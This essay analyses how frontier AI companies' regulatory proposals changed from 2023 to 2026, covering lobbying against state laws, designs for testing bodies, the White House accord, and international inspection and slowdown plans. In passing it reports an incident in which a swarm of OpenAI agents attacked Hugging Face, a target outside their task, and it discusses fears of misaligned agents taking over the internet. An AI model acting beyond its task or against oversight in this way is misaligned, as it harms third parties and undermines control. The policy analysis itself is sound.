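In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei opposed the clause in the New York Times in June, calling a ten-year ban too blunt and proposing a federal transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them.

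Supporters of preemption then turned to elections, mainly through super PACs, political funds that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation does not establish what OpenAI wanted. Meta's spending is easier to interpret because the company funded its own groups. It set up the first of these in August and September 2025. By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into its groups, according to the New York Times.

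That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then, the companies and investors who wanted fewer state rules had committed about eight times as much.

This spending is better evidence of what the donors wanted than an essay or testimony, because it cost them money. But it concerned state laws, and none of these groups campaigned about international inspectors. A donor could oppose fifty state regimes and still support one strict federal law or a treaty, though OpenAI's March proposal did not offer a strict federal law in exchange.

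### What the companies kept

In February 2025, in the same week as Vance's speech, Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" that gave too little attention to the risks of AI. It wrote that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help to measure global security risks, including through third-party evaluators. Anthropic was asking for legal duties, but under national oversight, since each government would deal with "developers building in their countries". After the administration published its Action Plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's provisions on safety testing and said that transparency standards were still needed.

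Government testing also continued. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Both companies were still letting a foreign government institute test their models six months after Google proposed a norm that would make such tests unnecessary.

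In November OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*, which said that the risks of superintelligent systems were potentially catastrophic and that nobody should deploy such systems without a robust way to control them. It called for minimal new burdens on existing AI, but wanted companies to work closely with government agencies in several countries on superintelligence. The post drew the same distinction between ordinary AI and superintelligence as the founders' 2023 post, but left out the authority with powers to inspect, audit and restrict deployment. OpenAI therefore still held that superintelligence would require international cooperation, but had dropped the proposal that could have opened its own sites to inspection.

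About ten days earlier, OpenAI (2025) had written to the White House's science office about energy and infrastructure, praising the administration's Action Plan. The company was evidently still willing to discuss catastrophic risk in public, but its letters to the administration were about other subjects.

### Why the requests changed

A changed view of risk is the least supported explanation. In 2023 Altman told Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time. In his written testimony of May 2025, he was confident of reaching AGI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. By his earlier reasoning, licensing had become more urgent. OpenAI did not argue in its March submission that models had turned out safer than it had feared.

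China features heavily in the submissions. DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open model, in January 2025, and OpenAI argued that state regulation would help China because states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but Platformer noted that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was well known. Anthropic also cited R1, but as a reason to expand government testing. In its tests, the model had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious.

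The change of administration explains more, especially the companies' silence about international bodies. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, addressed the UN Security Council. The UN's *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that the US representative said his country "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control in global governance of AI". Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quotes him as rejecting "centralized control and global governance", which is broader because it would include arrangements without a central authority. Under either wording, the US government had refused the consent that an international inspectorate would need. The next day the General Assembly went ahead with a dialogue on AI governance, and the UN planned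 a 40-member scientific panel, but neither would have inspectors.

Kratsios spoke six months after the companies filed their submissions, so his statement cannot have influenced them. But officials had already made their general attitude clear when the companies filed, and the submissions reflect it. Anthropic presented its requests as matters of national security, and OpenAI wrote of "freedom-focused" proposals.

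But the Trump administration can't be the reason OpenAI offered only voluntary testing, while Anthropic, which faced the same officials, asked for compulsory tests under some conditions. It also can't be the reason OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when Biden was still president.

Commercial interest fits that longer record better. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws and liability, Google did not want developers to be responsible for customers' misuse, and Meta defended the open models its strategy depended on. Anthropic's proposals also suited a company that was already paying for extensive tests. These interests existed in 2023 too, when asking for a future regulator had little downside for OpenAI and pleased the senators who were listening. Most likely, OpenAI had wanted to avoid specific duties all along, and the new administration removed its reason to keep asking for general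 ones.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In September, while Trump was still president, the company called for mandatory national regulation. By then his administration had taken an interest in testing after Mythos and had used export controls to shut down a competitor's model, so a predictable federal law was more attractive than it had been in March 2025. OpenAI's own models had also become much more dangerous, which may have changed some minds inside the company.

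## What kind of testing body do the companies now propose?

In June and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each published a design for testing frontier models in the United States. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models and expect the tests to become compulsory. They disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. Anthropic wants a government agency that can act against the developer, while OpenAI wants a government tester that can only give advice. Hassabis wants a body funded mostly by the industry, and models would eventually have to pass its tests before they could be released in the United States.

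To compare the plans, suppose an American company that earned $2 billion from AI last year has trained a model using 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and wants to release it on 1 March. The model can hack into a hospital's network. The company has added filters to stop customers from using this ability, but doesn't know that a skilled attacker could get past them within a day.

### Anthropic's aviation regulator

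In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he no longer thought transparency was enough. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, expecting to learn from the evidence what needed regulating. He thought Mythos had now provided that evidence on hacking, and that biological risks might soon follow.

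This history omits Amodei's July 2023 request to the Senate for compulsory tests and a ban on deploying models that failed them. His 2026 plan is therefore largely a return to his earlier position.

He based his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Frontier developers would have to submit their models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release that threatened public safety. He thought the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he didn't want to legislate for that yet.

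Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. This time the company set a threshold, proposing to cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

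The company in the example is covered, and its model would go through the following steps:

1. The company tests the model for the four risks and publishes a summary when it releases the model. Every six months it also publishes a report on the risks from all the models it offers to customers, and from any substantially riskier ones that its staff use internally.
2. An independent evaluator reads the unredacted report, examines the company's most capable models and asks questions. It discovers that the filters are weak and publishes a review disagreeing with the company. The evaluator has to protect trade secrets but is otherwise mostly free to publish its concerns.
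3. A government agency reads the review. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on, the agency can seek a fine or forbid the company to release further covered models until it fixes the problem. In an extreme case, it can seek to restrict the model already on sale.

None of these steps requires the company to wait for the evaluator before 1 March. Unlike a new aircraft, the model could therefore reach customers before any outsider had looked at it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as an agency able to block releases "from Day 1". That description fits his essay better than the framework, in which Anthropic offered a range of options for the blocking power and suggested that lawmakers might begin with a lighter version. The company also acknowledged that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, which is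 a practical reason not to make every release depend on them.

Anthropic listed several possible limits on the agency. It might have to ask a court for any remedy. It might be allowed to act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or a finding by the evaluator, rather than on its own opinion of the risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Two days after Anthropic published these ideas, the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 under export controls. According to TechCentral, Anthropic said the negotiation that followed had no rules, protocol or playbook.

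The framework leaves open who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic suggested government money or a common industry fund, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. In high-stakes cases, the government could assign evaluators at random from those it rated highly. This would address companies shopping around for a lenient auditor more directly than OpenAI's plan, under which each company hires its own.

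### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June. The Institute for Security and Technology later gave its critique the same title. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the plan would give a civilian agency the job that Trump's executive order had given to the National Security Agency.

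CAISI would recommend ways to make the model safer but could not approve or block its release. It would also have to meet a deadline set by law. OpenAI did not propose a number of days, so suppose Congress chooses 45 and the company submits its model on 15 January. CAISI finds the weak filters in early February and recommends stronger ones. The company can follow the advice or release the model unchanged on 1 March, as long as it publishes what CAISI found and how it responded.

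If CAISI is busy with two other models and doesn't finish in time, the company may release its model without penalty, and the public learns nothing about the filters.

In her critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan calls this the crux of the design, because the duty is weakest when the agency is most overloaded. She thinks disclosure before release and liability afterwards could work for most of what the plan covers, but would work badly for the worst disasters, because damages awarded by a court cannot undo them. She suggests a missed deadline could instead trigger a time-limited extension. In the example, another two weeks might be enough for CAISI to find the problem.

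Still, a deadline protects companies from a slow, understaffed agency. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to roughly $100 million a year. He expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because the companies can pay them much more.

A release test would also miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's proposal partly covers this gap with periodic assessments by private organisations that CAISI has certified. The assessors would examine powerful models in internal use and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human help. They would send their findings to CAISI to inform policymakers, but nobody would gain the power to stop the internal use.

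Khan questions the use of private assessors. She argues that with only about five frontier developers to assess, government staff might be able to start sooner and stay more independent. She also notes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that CAISI would develop one with the companies. The companies could therefore influence what counts as dangerous even if officials wrote the final text.

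OpenAI also wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Khan warns that Congress could do this much faster than CAISI could develop its methods, leaving a period with no working state or federal rules. Anthropic set a stricter condition. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and says any preemption should still be "surgical". The disagreement has practical consequences because Illinois, unlike the federal government, has already enacted an annual audit requirement.

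OpenAI's plan is much firmer than the "purely voluntary" partnership it proposed in March 2025, but much weaker than the licensing agency Altman described to senators in 2023.

### Hassabis's industry-funded body

In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers and is supervised by a federal agency. He expected AI companies to provide most of the new body's funding, because it would need first-rate researchers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on security tests.

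The body would decide which models to cover based on their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. Anthropic thought lawmakers might eventually need a capability-based threshold like this as dangerous models became cheaper to train. However, a company may not know whether its model is covered until after training, whereas a threshold based on computing power gives more warning.

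At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported the period as "at least 30 days", but Hassabis's own text sets 30 days as the maximum, so the company in the example could submit its model in the last week of February. The body might find the weak filters in time, and the company might repair them. The company could also release the model anyway, or never submit it.

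Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the example model failed, the company would have to improve its filters and try again. This second stage would be stricter than the summer's other two plans, which would let the release go ahead on 1 March. But Hassabis did not say who would judge whether the tests were good enough, or when. Making the tests compulsory would also require a law. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it. Without such a law, a standards body would have no more power over a developer than UK AISI had when Anthropic did not send it Mythos 5.1.

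Under Hassabis's plan, developers would also work with the body to fix problems found after release. TechCentral suggests that this could have allowed an orderly repair of Fable 5 instead of its abrupt suspension. However, the government could still use its export-control powers against a model that had passed every test.

Demis Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally "before year-end", and said his talks with the administration had gone well, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A private body was probably more acceptable to the White House than a new agency. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

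The heads of three other companies responded favourably within a day, TechCentral reported. Microsoft's Satya Nadella wanted a system that promotes innovation and choice "while avoiding any one model drop that breaks the world". Elon Musk called the plan thoughtful and a good starting point for discussions. Altman also signalled support.

It is unclear how far Altman's support went. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had ruled out giving CAISI that power. Altman may have changed his mind by July, or he may have endorsed the general direction of Hassabis's plan without accepting its final stage.

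### Talks and an accord

In September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Within days, it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. These positions are compatible if the law requires developers to submit to the new body, as brokers must submit to FINRA. Without such a law, the body would be another voluntary scheme. Senator Bernie Sanders raised this objection at an event in Washington and called for binding international rules in place of "voluntary standards from the industry".

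By 28 September the project was reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information). The next day, technology leaders signed a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the signatory companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

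Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control in the accord. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check the monitoring. The company will also hire outside auditors to assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of its board will review the audits and enforce repairs. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards.

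If the company in the example had signed the accord, its auditor might well find the weak filters, but only the company's own board would be responsible for making it fix them. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The Standards Authority appears not to have begun work by early December, so Hassabis's year-end target looked very ambitious. Drafting rules that three competitors can accept would take time. The accord may also have made the project less urgent by giving the companies a voluntary arrangement that the president had already approved.

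### Five principles for a law

Amodei, whose company was in those talks, asked for much more on 30 November. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. That made legislation more plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei offered what he called an early outline of a law with five principles. The details below come from Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

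1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they begin to train it and when staff begin to use it, as well as when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. A government agency, or a third party it had approved, would test models and audit developers. If the risk was unacceptable, the authorities could stop a release and also stop training or internal use.
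3. Developers would admit independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
4. After a large advance in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
5. Models that reached certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. The authorities could halt training or deployment if they did not.

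The plans from June and July deal mainly with models being prepared for release to customers. Under these principles, the authorities could have stopped the example model during training, months before 1 March, if its security was too weak given its hacking ability.

The waiting period works differently because it doesn't delay sales. If the company finished training on 15 January and the model passed its tests, customers could have it on 1 March. The company's researchers could not use it to help build a successor until at least mid-March, or mid-April under the longer wait. Amodei compared the delay to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The delay would give people time to study a model before it helped create another. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei proposed for everyone.

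Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and said that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wrote, as quoted by the blog thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic evidently did not think the Standards Authority was enough on its own.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but doubted that some of the principles would have much effect. A company that wanted to mislead regulators could probably write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed little. The major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences. The authorities could respond to a bad result by using their power to stop a model, but a law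 would still have to specify how bad the result must be.

The table compares the four plans. Where a plan has stages, it shows the final one.

| Plan | Who tests? | Who pays? | Who can block? | Who is covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | The developer and an independent evaluator; possibly a government agency later | Undecided; perhaps government or a common industry fund | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Developers above 10<sup>25</sup> operations that also have large AI revenue or research spending |
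| OpenAI, June | CAISI before release; private assessors periodically | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for their annual audits | Nobody | The most capable models, with no figure given |
| Hassabis, July | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly the industry | The standards body, because a model must pass its tests | Models above benchmark scores that the body sets |
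| Amodei, November | A government agency or a third party it approves | Unclear | The authorities, including during training and internal use | Developers at or near the frontier |

### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but wrote that he disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", CNA reported. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has similarly warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts.

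Altman answered that the industry needs to coordinate to have enough time to develop AI safely. Hassabis had partly anticipated the charge in his July text. He exempted models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and proposed a board with members from outside the large companies. Under his proposal, any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model, and he thought the designation would carry prestige.

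These exemptions help a small company only while its models remain behind the frontier. Khan describes the tests and audits in OpenAI's plan as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt more small developers, but would make the system somewhat less safe. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt even if its model was as good at hacking as the one in the example. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover that model, but the small company would have to bear the expense. Public funding would ease this conflict, because CAISI could test a start-up's model without charging the company.

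Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the recent warnings about AI irresponsible and suggested that they were part of a coordinated campaign, CNA reported. He did not say how a testing body should work. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use, so it would probably lose money if those companies slowed down. Nvidia and Meta both signed the White House accord, but neither seems to have published a detailed design for a testing body.

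Gomez's charge applies most strongly to one power Hassabis wanted the body to have, which was to coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Competition law normally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, and a good safety reason might not protect them. Hassabis wanted federal oversight of the body, which would make such an agreement easier to defend. If the companies set up the body by themselves, smaller rivals and the public would have to trust that they were slowing down for safety and not for profit.

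## Do the companies want inspection that crosses borders?

The testing bodies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis proposed in the summer of 2026 would all be American. When the companies' leaders discussed international measures that year, they mostly asked for shared standards, access to technology and agreements between governments. Altman brought up the IAEA again but did not mention inspectors this time. Amodei proposed agreements with China but also wanted to cut off its supply of advanced chips.

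### The IAEA again, with fewer powers

Altman said in February 2026 that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI internationally, and especially to respond quickly when circumstances change. He was giving a keynote at a summit in New Delhi on the 19th, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He also said that AI urgently needed some regulation or safeguards. He thought early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

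In 2023 Sam Altman and his co-founders wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. In his New Delhi speech, Altman mentioned only coordination and rapid response as roles for such a body. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported the speech under a headline about a "global AI regulator", which was more than he asked for.

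Altman's fifteen-minute speech had little room for institutional design, so its omission of inspection is weak evidence that he had given up on the idea. The agency he chose, the IAEA, is best known for its inspectors, but it also helps countries respond to nuclear accidents. An AI body that only helped countries respond to accidents would never need to enter an American data centre.

It is harder to explain why Altman did not ask governments to start drafting a treaty. If superintelligence was two years away in February 2026, they needed to start almost immediately. OpenAI's founders had written about a danger that might arrive within ten years, which left some time to negotiate.

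He also warned in the speech that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin. He preferred shared control, even if some things went wrong as a result. An agency that could forbid a deployment anywhere in the world would itself be a powerful central institution, and he did not say how much power he would accept it having.

### A forum for those who follow the rules

Altman made a fuller proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. He wanted a "US-led international forum" that would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's abilities and risks. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Participants would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Executives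 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had just discussed common standards with world leaders at a G7 summit in France, where the idea of a forum was credited to Altman.

This forum would rely more on offering members benefits, which it could withdraw if they misbehaved, than on inspecting them to find out whether they had broken a rule.

The forum has more power over countries that import AI than over the companies that make it. Suppose Brazil wants to use OpenAI's best model in its hospitals, and the forum requires it to meet a security standard first. If Brazil ignores the standard, the forum can cut off its access, which is a serious threat as long as Brazil can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Now suppose OpenAI skips a safety test the forum requires. The forum can't usefully deny OpenAI its own model. It could ask member countries to stop buying from the company, but it would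 first have to learn about the skipped test, and OpenAI has the records.

Altman did say the forum could be "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against commercial pressure to race unsafely. It would probably need inspectors as well as benefits to do this. In the nuclear system, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Altman may have had something similar in mind, since he cited the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

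SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because companies train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. Inspectors could visit a data centre much as they visit an enrichment plant, but would find it much harder to tell what the chips were computing. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that the G7 should accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

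The proposed forum develops an idea from 2023, so it is less of a retreat from that year's position than it might seem. Altman told Senator Durbin then that the United States could set standards for other countries because they depended on American technology. The forum would leave the leading role to the government of the United States, where OpenAI is based.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

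Amodei had proposed a club of his own three weeks earlier, in the June essay where he also proposed an aviation-style regulator. He wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members would freely share chips and chip-making equipment while denying them to adversaries. They would also defend each other with AI, for example by producing drones and cyber defences together, and reject its use for repression. Other countries could join once they were prepared to meet the coalition's standards, and Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join.

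He wanted members to coordinate their safety rules on biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Companies could then follow compatible standards in every member country, and regulators could learn from each other. But each nation would retain "full authority over its own affairs". A British regulator would therefore have no right to inspect Anthropic's offices in San Francisco unless the United States granted it one.

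The Decoder, a technology news site, described the plan as Cold War logic applied to AI. That description fits the supply chain policy, but the Cold War rivals also negotiated limits on their weapons, and Amodei proposed nothing similar in June. He wrote that the coalition would put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remained committed to repression. By September he also wanted to negotiate with those regimes.

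### The employees' letter

On 28 July, between Amodei's two essays, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research themselves. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

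The case for acting together is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, as the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests. If Anthropic slows down for three months and OpenAI doesn't, Anthropic loses customers and the world is hardly any safer. Neither loses much to the other if both slow down, but each has to be able to see that the other has done so. Fortune (2026) wrote about the need to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

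There were 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists Microsoft, the French company Mistral and the start-up Thinking Machines. Amodei signed, along with two other Anthropic founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-written OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority and had since moved to Safe Superintelligence Inc., also signed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage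 risks*.

According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. A signature from someone at Google or Meta is evidence only of that person's view.

The letter is better evidence of support for cross-border verification than Altman's speech or his forum, because nobody can control the pace of AI development internationally without some way to check who is doing it. But the signatories asked for research and government support, which required nothing of their employers. They also didn't say who would use the verification tools once they existed. Some signatories might want international inspectors in Anthropic's data centres, while others might want American officials to inspect American companies, with hardware used to monitor everyone else.

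### Agreements with rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. He had changed his mind since the summer because he thought AI was advancing much faster now that it had begun to help build its successors, and because he was alarmed by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. In 2023, he had considered a slowdown pointless because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them.

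The first step was for companies to accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. The second was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in the New Indian Express, describes the support he wanted as an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors agree to slow down.

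In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. Anthropic can't take this step itself. The fullest account of it is in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Together with the opinion article, it suggests a ladder of four levels:

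1. Governments ban the use of AI to help make biological weapons.
2. They require tests of powerful models before release, covering hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend).
3. They agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement.
4. They pause frontier development altogether. Amodei thought this unlikely, because verifying it would be extremely difficult.

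The first two levels might work without foreign inspectors. Researchers in China and the United States can test the other country's publicly available models for dangerous biological knowledge. Each government could also test its own companies' models before release and share the results, though the other government would have to trust the results.

A speed limit would be much harder to check from abroad. Amodei's precedent was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles. The New Indian Express objects that, although satellites could count missiles, nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are building a better model or suggesting recipes. For comparison, the article cites the 1963 nuclear test ban, which prohibited tests that other countries could detect from a distance (in the atmosphere, in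 space and under water) but allowed underground tests, which they could not.

Amodei conceded that companies might find ways around limits on inputs such as computing power. Harack and colleagues estimated that states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about what data centres compute. Until then, China and the United States could enforce a speed limit on each other only by letting people look inside the companies, and even that might not be enough. If Amodei wants the third level soon, he needs something very close to international inspection.

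### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei also asked the United States to widen its lead over China by withholding advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling, and preventing unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he said the democracies' lead should be "as large as possible". This request seems to conflict with slowing down, and it gives China a reason to distrust any agreement he proposes.

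Amodei answered that the democracies can slow only as much as their lead allows. His reasoning, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, was that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them. He thought such projects would take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and could give China military dominance even if nothing went wrong.

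If the American lead were nine months, the companies could slow down by six months and still be three months ahead, but slowing by a year would put them behind. If export controls extended the lead to eighteen months, they could slow by a year and stay ahead. Amodei also argued that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. He had told the Senate in 2023 that a lead would allow strict rules at home, and he now thought it would also help to reach an agreement with China.

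This answer is too slow for a danger Amodei raised in the same essay. He worried that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, but the lead would grow over three to five years, and a treaty that depends on it would come no sooner.

China may also refuse to negotiate while it is behind. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles when they agreed on the SALT limits. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders believe they have little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that they might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI projects, if they believed American companies were close to AGI.

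A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models an AI race between two players. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply does not stop it. A two-player model can't establish what China would do, but this one suggests that sharing incident data with Beijing could help. That would take little effort, and Amodei's plan neglects it. By the article's count, he gave it one sentence and gave chips three paragraphs.

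Amodei could reply that China would have even less reason to accept limits if it had more chips. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic credits American export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' large lead in computing power. According to NDTV, China has continuously narrowed the gap in AI despite the controls. Measures against distillation also suit Anthropic commercially, since a rival could use distillation to copy much of what Claude can do at a fraction of the cost.

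Export controls would be a particular obstacle to inspection. To prove that it was respecting a speed limit, China would have to reveal where its data centres were and what chips they contained, including any smuggled ones. It would be giving this information to a country trying to cut off its chip supply.

Amodei kept his position on exports after the objections. On 30 November he restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to the Greek site InfoCom, he wanted to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and end remote access from China to data centres.

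Other company leaders were vaguer about the international part of his plan. Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators, but his post did not mention coordination between governments (reproduced in Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

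### What Washington and Beijing answered

Trump rejected the slowdown within three days. According to The New Indian Express, he called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Altman replied indirectly, "you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Trump and Amodei agreed that China must not catch up, but Trump used that danger to argue for lighter rules at home. He was also less strict about exports than Amodei and open to selling China some advanced Nvidia chips, NDTV reported. The administration had to consider China's control of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones.

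On 23 September Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to all, the Associated Press reported. Almost exactly a year earlier, the US representative had told the council that his country rejected centralised international control of AI.

Two days after the briefing, and after a visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. Amodei welcomed the steps in a footnote to his November essay.

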